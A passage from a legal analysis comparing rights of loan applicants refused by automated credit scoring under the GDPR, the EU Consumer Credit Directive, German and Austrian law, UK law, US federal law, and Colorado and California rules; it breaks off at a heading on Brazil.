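Referring an application to an employee normally only delays the result, and it gives the applicant little protection if the employee then refuses almost everyone with a low score. If the score comes from a credit bureau, the SCHUFA judgment covers this situation, because its test is how strongly the lender relies on the score, regardless of whether a person or a program at the bank applies it. The analogy is weaker if the bank calculated the score itself, because the Court was concerned with a gap between separate organisations, and a bank that runs its own model has the information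 the applicant needs. The main issue in that case is whether the employee had enough influence that the decision was no longer solely automated.

Granting less credit than requested is a partial refusal. Someone who asks for €10,000 to replace a broken heating system and gets €3,000 may be no better off than if the bank had refused. A credit card limit of €4,800 instead of €5,000 will hardly affect anyone significantly. A fixed percentage threshold would treat equal percentage reductions alike whatever the credit was for, so the purpose of the loan has to count as well as the amount.

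A higher interest rate can also affect a borrower significantly, even when the loan is granted. For a loan of €10,000 repaid in equal monthly instalments over five years, a rate of 9% instead of 6% costs the borrower about €855 more, which may well be significant for someone on a low income. A rate of 6.1% costs only about €28 more than 6%. The Wiesbaden court described the score as normally determining "whether and how" a lender contracts with someone, and "how" can include the price. If a bureau's score largely determines the price band, the judgment's reasoning may therefore extend to pricing, although the case concerned a refusal.

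Blocking a credit application for suspected fraud can have the same effect as refusing it for a low score. The effect is small if the system only pauses the application until the applicant confirms her identity by text message, but she loses the loan if it permanently rejects her because her address resembles one in a fraud file. Recital 71 mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, but a bank that relies on this exception has to identify a law that permits the decision and protects the applicant.

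### When is automation "necessary" for a contract?

For most of these outputs, a bank would like to rely on the contract exception, because that exception requires neither consent nor a special statute. Its scope depends on the meaning of "necessary", which Article 22 doesn't define.

On a narrow reading, automation is necessary only if no other effective method would intrude less on the applicant's rights. The European data protection authorities took this approach in their guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in 2018. A bank whose employees could decide the same application within two days would then struggle to show that it needs software. On a wider reading, only the decision itself must be necessary for the contract. The argument for this reading is that a lender must assess creditworthiness before it lends, and the law should not prescribe whether a person or a program does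 so.

The volume of applications is the best practical argument for the wider reading. If a lender gets 5,000 applications a day and each takes an employee 15 minutes, it would need about 156 people working eight hours a day to decide them all. The guidelines state that human involvement can sometimes be impractical because of the quantity of data.

But the lender could automate only the approvals. If its software would approve 70% of the applications, employees would decide the remaining 1,500, which would take about 47 people instead of 156. This arrangement resembles the individual study that the European Commission suggested in 1992. A narrow reading could require it where the loans are large enough to pay for it. For a €200 purchase on credit, the employee's time might cost more than the lender earns.

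A refusal also fits awkwardly into the exception for decisions "necessary for entering into" a contract, because it prevents the contract. Lenders answer that they can't decide on applications without being able to refuse them. This argument is persuasive for the assessment as a whole, but it doesn't explain why software must make the final refusal.

If the contract exception fails, explicit consent is a poor substitute. The GDPR recognises consent only if people give it freely, which is doubtful if applicants who refuse cannot get the loan. A lender can solve this by also offering a decision by an employee on comparable terms, but doing so shows that it could have offered one to everybody.

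### The Commission's rewrite

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a proposed package of amendments to EU digital laws, would rewrite Article 22 to resolve this dispute in favour of the wider reading. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations that opposes the change, the article would turn from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Automation could also count as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision.

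The new structure would allow automated decisions only in three cases, which are the same decisions that the current prohibition permits as exceptions. The difference lies in interpretation, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The CJEU also relied on the prohibition when it held that applicants don't have to invoke Article 22 themselves. EDRi fears that the provision would lose its role as a structural safeguard.

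The new test of necessity would have a more direct effect, because a lender with 50 trained credit officers could leave all refusals to software and still use the contract exception. Supporters see this as a clarification that gives businesses legal certainty. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected to the package partly because it would make automated decisions easier. If paragraph 3 remained unchanged, applicants could still demand human intervention after a refusal, so the quality of that review would matter more.

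The member states resisted from the beginning. Early in 2026, the Council, which represents them, was discussing a compromise text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been removed from that text. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* said more firmly that the proposal to weaken the article was "no longer present". The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

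The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) both summarise the October position. They describe several amendments to the GDPR, such as a longer deadline for reporting data breaches, but list no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the deletion that EDRi reported, although summaries can omit smaller changes, for instance to the test of necessity. Only the wording of the Council's document can show whether it leaves Article 22 entirely unchanged.

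The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and that the Council kept the existing one. The definition matters for automated decisions because the GDPR, including Article 22, protects people only when an organisation processes their personal data.

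The European Parliament's committees for civil liberties and for industry, which share responsibility for the proposal, published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft report does not bind Parliament, which had still not adopted a position on 22 October 2026. Rudl expected it to do so in February 2027. Once it does, Parliament and the Council can begin to negotiate a common text with the Commission. Until they adopt that text and it takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, as interpreted in the SCHUFA judgment.

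## What can an applicant demand under EU consumer credit law?

Under Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, a bank owes a loan applicant a human review if software took part in assessing her, even if an employee genuinely decides every application. Article 22 of the GDPR requires no review in that case. Member states had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025, and those laws apply from 20 November 2026. A directive binds states, not lenders, so an applicant relies on her national statute, which the courts interpret in the light of the directive.

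### Explanation, hearing and review

Article 18(8) gives the consumer a right to "request and obtain from the creditor human intervention". Under this right, she can get a clear explanation of how the creditor assessed her creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision.

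The review has to cover both the assessment and the decision because Article 18(6) allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer will probably meet her obligations. If the assessment was negative, the reviewer has to replace it with a positive one before approving the loan, for example by recording that the applicant has a permanent job the model did not account for.

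A score below the cut-off is not necessarily a negative assessment in this sense. If the default risk is 10% at the cut-off of 600 and the odds of repayment double every 20 points, as assumed earlier, the applicant with 584 points has a default risk of about 16% and about an 84% chance of repaying. The bank refuses her because loans at that risk lose money, not because she is unlikely to repay. Article 18(6) sets no percentage, and a court could require more than a better-than-even chance of repayment. But the bank can't treat its own cut-off as a legal limit on what the reviewer may approve.

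The reviewer must also consider more than the bank's profit. Under Article 18(1), the lender carries out the assessment in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. An applicant may therefore convince the reviewer that an entry is false and still be refused because the instalments would leave her too little to live on.

Other parts of Article 18 also give her grounds for a challenge. The lender must use relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other circumstances, and must verify it appropriately. It may not use sensitive data, such as health data, or information from social networks, and it may not base the assessment on her credit history alone. A settled debt listed as open is inaccurate, so the applicant with 584 points can cite a breach of the directive as well as an unfair result. The lender must document its procedures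 and the information it used, so a reviewer should have a file to examine.

If the reviewer approves a loan by mistake, Article 18(7) bars the lender from later using the faulty assessment as grounds to cancel the agreement or change it to the borrower's detriment, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. The rule protects borrowers, but it may also make reviewers more cautious.

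Article 18(9) also requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. Where applicable, the lender must tell her that the assessment is based on automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

The right to a review under Article 18(8) does not require a refusal, so someone who asked for €10,000 and got €3,000 can also request one. Lenders must inform consumers of this right in general, but only refused applicants get the notice with the procedure.

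It is less clear whether a borrower can use this right to contest her interest rate. She can argue that a lender always grants credit at a particular price, and that the same score determined both the approval and the price. The lender can reply that the review concerns "the decision on the granting of the credit", so a borrower who has her loan has nothing to contest.

### "Involves" and "solely"

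Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, whereas Article 18(8) of the directive applies where the creditworthiness assessment, which comes before the decision, "involves" automated processing. The directive can therefore apply even when software does only part of the assessment.

Whether Article 22 applies when a loan officer signs off a score depends on what she did before confirming the result. Suppose a model calculates a score of 584, her screen displays it with a recommendation to refuse, and she clicks to confirm. Under an amendment to Germany's former data protection act, available from the legal database juris, a decision was solely automated in particular if no person had evaluated the substance and decided on that basis. By this standard, the refusal is automated if she only clicks, but it would be her decision if she had read the file for ten minutes and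 could have approved the loan.

The applicant can't see whether the bank's officer really made the decision. The evidence is in the bank's records, and the bank has an interest in describing its officer as a real decision-maker. Under Article 18(8) she doesn't need that evidence. She can request a review whatever the officer did, because the bank used the model's score in its assessment.

| How the bank reached its refusal | Solely automated (Article 22)? | Involves automated processing (Article 18(8))? |
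|---|---|---|
| Software refuses at 584 points | Yes | Yes |
| An officer confirms the refusal without examining the file | Yes, by the former German standard | Yes |
| An officer weighs the score against other facts and refuses | No | Yes |
| An officer works through paper payslips by hand | No | No |

In the third case, a credit bureau's score may still be an automated decision by the bureau under the SCHUFA judgment if the officer draws strongly on it. The applicant would then have rights against the bureau under the GDPR as well as a right to a review by the bank.

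It is unclear how much automation an assessment needs before it "involves" automated processing. Read literally, the word covers even a spreadsheet that subtracts rent from income, and almost every lender uses one. The European Parliament's summary of the directive is similarly broad, with the right applying "whenever" the assessment involves automated processing. A lender could argue for a narrower reading, because it makes little sense to explain the "logic and risks" of a subtraction. Credit scores fall under the directive on either reading.

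Article 18(8) applies alongside Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives the applicant a right to a review but does not specify when a lender may refuse credit solely by automated means, so such a refusal still needs one of the GDPR's exceptions. The European Commission's proposal to widen the necessity test in Article 22 would not by itself affect the right to a review under Article 18(8).

### Which loans the directive covers

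The previous directive, from 2008, did not apply to loans below €200 or above €75,000. The new directive has no lower limit and generally covers loans of up to €100,000. It also covers larger loans for renovating a home if no mortgage or similar security backs them. It applies to interest-free credit too, including most "buy now, pay later" offers, in which a payment company typically pays the shop and the customer pays the company weeks later or in instalments.

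A shop that merely lets its own customers pay later can be exempt. Germany's version of the exemption is in Section 506 of the Civil Code, as amended by the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* of 12 May 2026 (BGBl. 2026 I No. 139). To qualify, the seller must grant the deferral itself, free of charge, for no more than 50 days after delivery, and may charge only limited costs for late payment. For online sellers that are not small or medium-sized businesses, the limit is 14 days, and no third party may take over the claim.

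Suppose a customer wants to buy shoes for €80 and pay within 30 days. If a small shop offers the deferred payment itself, the purchase is exempt from these rules, so they give her no right to a review if she is refused. If a large online retailer or a payment company offers the same terms, the rules apply. The customer sees the same checkout button in each case and may not know who her creditor is.

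Agreements that existed on 20 November 2026 largely stay under the old law. Article 2 lists the new provisions that apply to existing open-ended agreements, and Article 18 is not among them. A customer who opened a credit card account in 2025 and asks for a higher limit in 2027 may therefore have no right to a review under Article 18, unless the increase amounts to a new agreement.

### What mortgage applicants have instead

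The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover loans secured by a mortgage or loans for buying land or a building. Residential mortgages fall under Directive 2014/17/EU, the Mortgage Credit Directive. Its Article 18(5) requires a lender to tell an applicant without delay that it has refused her and, where applicable, that the decision is based on automated processing. If the lender refused her because of a database search, it must also disclose the result and identify the database. She can use this information to have a false entry corrected under the GDPR, but the Mortgage Credit Directive gives her no right to make the lender reconsider its decision.

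An applicant has the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR only if the decision was solely automated. If a loan officer used her own judgment to decide, the applicant does not have this right, even if the officer relied on a wrong figure from a credit model.

EU law thus gives someone refused a €300 instalment plan for a phone a more certain right to a review than someone refused a €300,000 mortgage. This may be because mortgage lenders involve employees more often, since they have to value the property and check more documents. Purely automated mortgage refusals may therefore be rare, which weakens the case for a right to have them reviewed. It doesn't weaken the case for correcting mistakes in a credit score that an employee relied on. A bank that already has a review procedure for consumer loans could offer it to mortgage applicants without waiting for the law to change.

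### What Article 18 leaves open

Article 18 sets no deadline for the review. Its words "without delay" apply to the notice of refusal. If the decision also falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the bank must respond to a request within one month, which it can extend by two months in some cases. The directive sets no such period for decisions made by an officer. How quickly an applicant needs the review depends on the credit. A two-week review may be acceptable for a car loan, but it is of little use to someone who wants to replace a broken washing machine and pay in instalments.

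The article also does not specify who conducts the review. The request goes to the creditor, and the wording does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who signed the refusal, or someone more senior. A bank would have a weak case for treating a rerun of the model as a review. The provision on the review does not repeat the word "human", but the article defines the review as part of human intervention, and Article 18(9) refers to a right to "human assessment".

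It is less clear whether the bank must explain why it upheld a refusal. Article 18(8) entitles the applicant to an explanation of the assessment. If the reviewer makes a new assessment that again uses the score, the applicant can claim an explanation of that one too. On a narrower reading, the bank must explain only its original assessment and may answer the request for review with a single sentence. The applicant would then not learn whether the reviewer had looked at her receipt for the settled debt, so the bank could easily hide a token review.

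Article 18 also contains no remedy for an applicant whose request the bank ignores, and it gives her no claim to the loan even if the refusal was wrong. Other articles of the directive require member states to provide for penalties and out-of-court dispute resolution, but states choose the penalties, and a fine on the bank does not get her the money. Damages could, in principle, cover the extra cost of a loan from another lender, but she would have to prove that a proper review would have changed the result.

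### Germany and Austria

National legislators could fill some of these gaps, but the directive limits how far they may go. It aims at full harmonisation, so states may not keep or introduce diverging rules on matters it regulates. They could probably set a 14-day deadline for reviews, since the directive sets none. A right to review by an outside body would be harder to defend, because under the directive applicants request the review from the creditor.

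Section 505a of Germany's Civil Code now requires a thorough credit assessment. For ordinary consumer loans, the assessment must show that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, where previously the lender needed only to have no substantial doubts that she would. The lender must also tell every refused applicant about the refusal without delay. This duty extends to mortgages, but only applicants for ordinary consumer loans get a referral to debt advice.

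The amended Civil Code does not contain the right to human intervention. According to the Bundestag, the legislation also amends the Federal Data Protection Act, and that act would be a natural place for a right triggered by the automated processing of personal data. The pre-contractual information on a loan must mention the consumer's rights under Section 30(7) of that act. The right's location matters for enforcement because data protection authorities supervise compliance with data protection law, while the financial regulator BaFin supervises lending.

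The Act gives BaFin new powers over non-bank lenders. BaFin can order measures against irregularities in how they arrange consumer credit, demand information from them and inspect them without a specific reason. A lender that defies an enforceable demand for information risks a fine of up to €300,000. These powers could expose a sham review procedure, but they apply to the lender and do not determine whether a particular applicant gets her loan.

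The Act also expands the list of infringements of consumer interests that can count as administrative offences. The additions include failing to notify an applicant of a refusal and failing to conduct the credit check correctly, but none covers a lender that ignores a request for human review. Another statute may penalise this, and the applicant could argue that the credit check itself was faulty. Still, a bank has a clearer incentive to send the refusal notice than to carry out the review.

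Austria's National Council passed the Consumer Credit Act 2026 (Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026, or VKrG 2026) on 21 May 2026, according to Parlament Österreich's *Bericht des Justizausschusses* (2026). The government's explanatory notes, available from the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt), list new rights to information and human intervention when a lender uses automated data processing to assess creditworthiness. The Austrian bar association ÖRAK noted in its comments that both were in Section 17(5) of the draft. Austria thus placed the right to human intervention next to the rules on credit checks, in a statute that consumer lenders already have to consult.

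Section 17(6) of the draft prohibited lending after a negative assessment. ÖRAK said this prohibition was new and that such lending had previously had consequences only under supervisory law. An Austrian reviewer who approves a loan before doing the assessment may therefore be breaking an express prohibition.

| Point | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Right to human intervention | Not in the Civil Code's rules on the credit check | Section 17(5) of the draft VKrG 2026 |
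| Negative assessment | Loan permitted only if repayment is likely | Express ban on lending |
| Exemptions for deferred payment | Depend on the size and type of seller, the period and third-party involvement | Depend on the size of the business and the period |

### Objections from retailers and lenders

Much of the opposition concerned the wider scope of the rules. Bitkom's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2025), the digital industry association's July 2025 comments on the German draft, defended buy now, pay later and purchase on invoice as established and consumer-friendly ways to pay. ÖRAK asked for simpler information duties for deferrals under 30 days and €500. Such proposals reflect a concern that rules designed for a loan of several thousand euros are too burdensome for small purchases such as a pair of shoes.

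The total cost of human review depends on how many people ask for it. Suppose a payment company earns €1.80 on a €60 purchase, and a review takes an employee 15 minutes and costs €10. A single review then uses up the earnings from more than five purchases. If the company refuses 1,000 of 10,000 customers, it earns €16,200 on the other 9,000 purchases. If 1% of the refused customers request a review, the ten reviews cost €100. If half of them do, the reviews cost €5,000, almost a third of those earnings. A company can reduce the number of requests by correcting faulty data before customers complain.

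The telecoms association VATM called for a clear legal basis in the Federal Data Protection Act for using credit data, according to Lobbyregister's *Rechtssichere Rahmenbedingungen für Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfungen im Zuge der Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2025). This is understandable, because the SCHUFA judgment left the legal basis for German credit scores in doubt, and companies that must check their customers' creditworthiness need to know which data they may lawfully use.

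Supporters of the wider scope argued that small debts add up. In the Austrian debate of 21 May 2026, recorded by Parlament Österreich, a speaker defending the Act warned that young people often underestimate the total of their instalments and build up "phantom debts". On this view, the size of a single purchase is not a reliable measure of how much protection a buyer needs. The argument mainly justifies the credit check, but requiring checks for more credit also leads to more refusals based on scores, and so to more people who may need a review.

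Consumer and debt advisers also pressed for more protection within the credit check. In *Faire Kreditvergabe ermöglichen* (2025), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) wanted the new law to make lenders assess an overdraft as if the customer had to repay it within twelve months. For a €3,000 overdraft, lenders would test whether the customer could afford €250 a month. The amended Section 505a contains no such assumption. In a statement to the Bundestag, Weinhold pointed out that Section 505a provides for a referral to debt advice only "gegebenenfalls" (where appropriate), and stressed that budget advice can improve people's ability to pay and prevent over-indebtedness. Such advice can help applicants who were correctly refused, for whom a review would only confirm that they can't afford the loan.

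Tschank, a member of the Austrian parliament for the right-wing opposition Freedom Party (FPÖ), objected that full harmonisation would force Austria to give up national rules that protected consumers better, and argued that the directive would hurt businesses too. The objection has some force for human review, because EU law may prevent a state from requiring an independent reviewer. In return, applicants in every member state get a right to a review that their lender cannot avoid by having an employee sign the refusal.

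## What do laws outside the EU give an applicant?

In the United Kingdom, unlike under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, an applicant has no right to a review if an employee was meaningfully involved in the refusal. Colorado law gives her a review even if an employee was involved, unless the review would not be commercially reasonable. US federal law lets her learn the reasons for a refusal and correct her credit file, but doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. Brazilian law gives her a right to a review, but software may carry it out.

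### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so the UK GDPR had the same prohibition of automated decisions with significant effects, and the same three exceptions (Financier Worldwide, *Automated decisions under the GDPR and the AI Act*, 2024). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The European Commission proposed a similar change in its Digital Omnibus.

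According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, Article 22A defines a significant decision as one with legal or similarly significant effects, and a solely automated decision as one that lacks meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government add detail by regulation.

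A British lender no longer has to show that it needs software to decide on a loan, so the EU dispute about the word "necessary" no longer matters in the UK. The lender still needs a lawful basis for using the data, as it does for any other processing. Article 22B rules out one basis, the Act's new category of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing crime. A lender that automatically blocks applications for suspected fraud therefore needs a different basis.

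In the UK, a refused applicant keeps about the same right to human intervention as before, but she can no longer argue that the lender should not have automated the refusal. If an employee was meaningfully involved in the refusal, Article 22C gives the applicant no right to a second decision, and UK law has no equivalent of the EU directive's wider right to a review.

Her rights against the credit bureau are also less certain than in the EU. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them because the EU court gave it after the UK had left. A British court could follow it or hold that only the lender makes the decision.

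The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Act came into force, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. They do not apply retroactively, so the old Article 22 still governs a refusal from January 2026. From 19 June 2026, organisations must also have a procedure for data protection complaints, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. If a lender ignores a request for human intervention, the applicant may therefore complain formally to the lender before the regulator becomes involved.

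The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions for consultation on 31 March 2026. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls the draft relatively dense, because it has to cover both the relaxed rules for ordinary data and the stricter ones for sensitive data. Most credit applications should fall under the relaxed rules, but account data can make it unclear which rules apply. If a bank scores an applicant's card payments, they may include payments to a clinic or a trade union, which could reveal sensitive facts about her.

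### Federal law in the United States

US federal law gives a refused applicant the right to know why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, generally gives a lender 30 days after a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If the lender refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B states that it is too vague to say only that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. A bank therefore may not simply tell the applicant with 584 points that the cut-off is 600. It must name what lowered her score, such as an unpaid debt.

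The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot state the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason from a sample form if the real reason is different. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing a circular should first confirm its status with the Bureau. The duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B, which makes no exception for complex models, so it applies even if the circulars have been withdrawn.

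Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it, disclose the credit score it used, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents. If she disputes an entry, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if she sends further information during that time. It must correct or delete an entry that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify.

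This procedure helps the applicant with the settled debt correct her credit report. The notice mentions an unpaid debt, the free report shows which one, and she sends her receipt to the bureau. Once the bureau corrects the entry, her score rises to 619. She can also ask the bureau to notify lenders that received her report in the past six months of the correction. But the bank does not have to reopen her application, so she has to apply again, and the car she wanted to buy may be gone by then.

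The procedure is weaker when the evidence conflicts. Bureaus commonly forward a dispute electronically to the creditor that reported the debt, and the entry may stay if that creditor insists it is correct. The applicant may then add a short statement to her file. A loan officer could read it and ask for the receipt, but the statement normally doesn't affect a scoring model's output.

One rule in Regulation B comes closer to a review. A lender that considers credit history must also consider, at the applicant's request, information she presents to show that this history does not accurately reflect her creditworthiness. She could submit a receipt or explain a period of unemployment. However, the rule covers the evaluation of an application. It does not provide for an appeal after a refusal or specify that a person must consider the information. An applicant who learns of the problem only from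 the refusal notice may have to apply again to use the rule.

Federal law gives the applicant a right to sue, which Colorado's new Act does not. She can claim damages if the lender fails to give proper reasons or the credit bureau fails to investigate her dispute properly. The court would decide whether they followed the required procedure, and would not normally order the lender to make the loan.

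### When Colorado's Act applies

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, goes further and gives consumers an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". It replaced a broader 2024 law on artificial intelligence that had never taken effect, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

The right applies when a system "materially influences" a consequential decision and the outcome is adverse. Consequential decisions include those about lending. The system's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the applicant. This trigger is wider than that in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), which concerns hiring, stresses that checking every output by hand does not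 exempt an organisation. If a loan officer weighs the 584 against other facts and refuses the loan, the applicant can request a review.

The condition that triggers Colorado's Act is narrower than the EU directive's "involves", at least on a literal reading. The Act excludes calculators and spreadsheets that a person has to analyse and that do not use machine learning, whereas the directive leaves the status of simple spreadsheets open.

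A higher price can also be an adverse outcome, but only if the terms are materially worse than those for similar consumers and are likely to limit or fundamentally alter access to the loan. Paying 9% instead of 6% might meet this test, but paying 6.1% almost certainly would not. Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention, so an applicant whose loan the system blocks for suspected fraud may have no right to a review there, although the same block could fall under Article 22 in the EU.

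The Colorado Department of Law adopted rules for the Act on 19 November 2026, after publishing drafts in August and October. The October draft contained a presumption that helps applicants. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that an individual score would be presumed to be a material influence if the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. The lender could rebut this, for example by showing that its officer independently analysed substantial evidence. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a narrower presumption. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that under the adopted rules, too, an output can count as a material influence because the responsible person reviewed it.

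### What is "commercially reasonable"?

A Colorado lender must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act does not define. According to National Law Review (2026), the adopted rules list factors that include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. The October draft also listed the type of review, whether the harm is reversible, how useful the available evidence is, and the company's size, and it made no single factor decisive.

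Suppose a large bank refuses a loan of $10,000, and the applicant sends a receipt for the debt that lowered her score. An employee could check it in 15 minutes, for about $10, and the check could reverse the refusal. The bank would struggle to show that this check is unreasonable. A small shop that refuses a customer a $60 instalment plan has a better case against review if she offers no new facts, because she loses little and can pay another way. The words "to the extent" also suggest that a lender might owe a quick check of a document even where a complete new assessment would cost too much.

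The October draft presumed that a review is reasonable when the adverse outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as food, shelter or medical care. Few loan refusals would qualify. A borrower who needs credit to avoid losing her home could try to rely on the presumption, but someone refused a credit card could not.

An example in the August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), shows how little a review might involve. A shop refuses a customer its store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which requires a reviewer to consider relevant,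 available primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. The applicant with the settled debt would have fared better even under that draft, because a review would likely include the consumer's own evidence if the system lacked important information.

Both drafts gave the company 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review. The August draft also required the company to answer with reasons specific to the evidence, and it let an applicant whose data had been corrected ask for a new decision. These rules would fill several gaps in the EU directive, although 45 days may be too long for an applicant who needs the money soon.

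### Banks and enforcement in Colorado

Banks have no general exemption from the Act. The Act has special rules for insurers and exempts many health organisations, but for credit it mainly avoids duplicate paperwork by letting a lender use its federal refusal notice if that notice also contains what Colorado requires. The Act also covers mortgages, unlike the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. A national bank might still argue that federal banking law overrides the Act.

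The right to correct data, which the Act ties to the Colorado Privacy Act, is less clear. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the new Act sets aside the privacy law's exception under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. But the Act sets aside only the exceptions in paragraphs (k), (n) and (o), and the exceptions for financial institutions and their data appear to be in other paragraphs. A bank could therefore accept that it must provide a human review but deny that state law requires it to correct data. The applicant would then need to use the federal dispute procedure to correct her file. Either way, the Act does not require anyone to correct a score, so she can challenge the open debt but cannot demand that the bank change her score of 584.

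The Act's weakest part is its enforcement. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties and consumer rights, and the Act gives consumers no new right to sue. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to do so, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. In its first-year budget, the legislature assumes that the department needs only 0.4 of an additional full-time position.

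A federal court order restricts enforcement further. xAI, an AI developer, had challenged the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April the court entered an order that the parties had agreed to. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the attorney general may not begin enforcement or an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make this request, or until 17 December 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI may decide not to file.

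Suppose xAI files in time and the court rejects its request on 1 March 2027. As Legal 500 describes the order, it would shield violations up to 15 March from enforcement. If a bank ignored an applicant's request in January, the attorney general could not pursue that violation later, and the applicant could not sue under the Act herself. The bank would still have broken the law, because the order does not suspend the Act.

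In a cover letter, the department had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind the attorney general, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The objection is reasonable for companies that have to hire and train reviewers, since the rules appeared only six weeks before the start date. But the promise also weakens the position of a single applicant, because one ignored request will seldom be egregious.

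### California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology are part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover financial and lending services, among other fields, but only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They therefore do not apply when a loan officer really evaluates the score, which is also the case in the UK but not in Colorado.

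The main right is to opt out: a consumer can tell the business not to use the technology for a decision about her. According to Legal 500, a business can in some cases offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out. The appeal must go to a person who considers what the consumer submits and can overturn the decision.

For the applicant with 584 points, the appeal would be more useful than the opt-out. She does not know about the false entry when she applies, so she has no particular reason to opt out. If she opted out anyway, an employee might read the same bureau report and refuse her because of the false debt. After a refusal, she can find the error and appeal with her receipt. Someone who knows in advance that a model will score her inaccurately, such as a recent immigrant with a short credit history, may prefer to opt out, but the business chooses which of the two to offer.

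Most bank customers will have neither right. California's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers the data people give a lender when they apply for a personal loan. It also exempts much of what lenders and bureaus do with credit reports under federal law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects that the limits of the underlying law may leave many automated systems outside the Californian rules. Colorado's Act covers data that California exempts (National Law Review, *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations*, 2026).

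The Californian exemption depends on the data, so banks are not exempt as such. Gramm-Leach-Bliley protects people who seek financial products for personal, family or household purposes. A self-employed carpenter who wants a loan to buy machines for her business is outside that definition, so the Californian rules may apply to her application, except for any credit report the bank uses. A neighbour who asks the same bank for a loan to renovate her kitchen would have to rely on federal law.

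### Brazil

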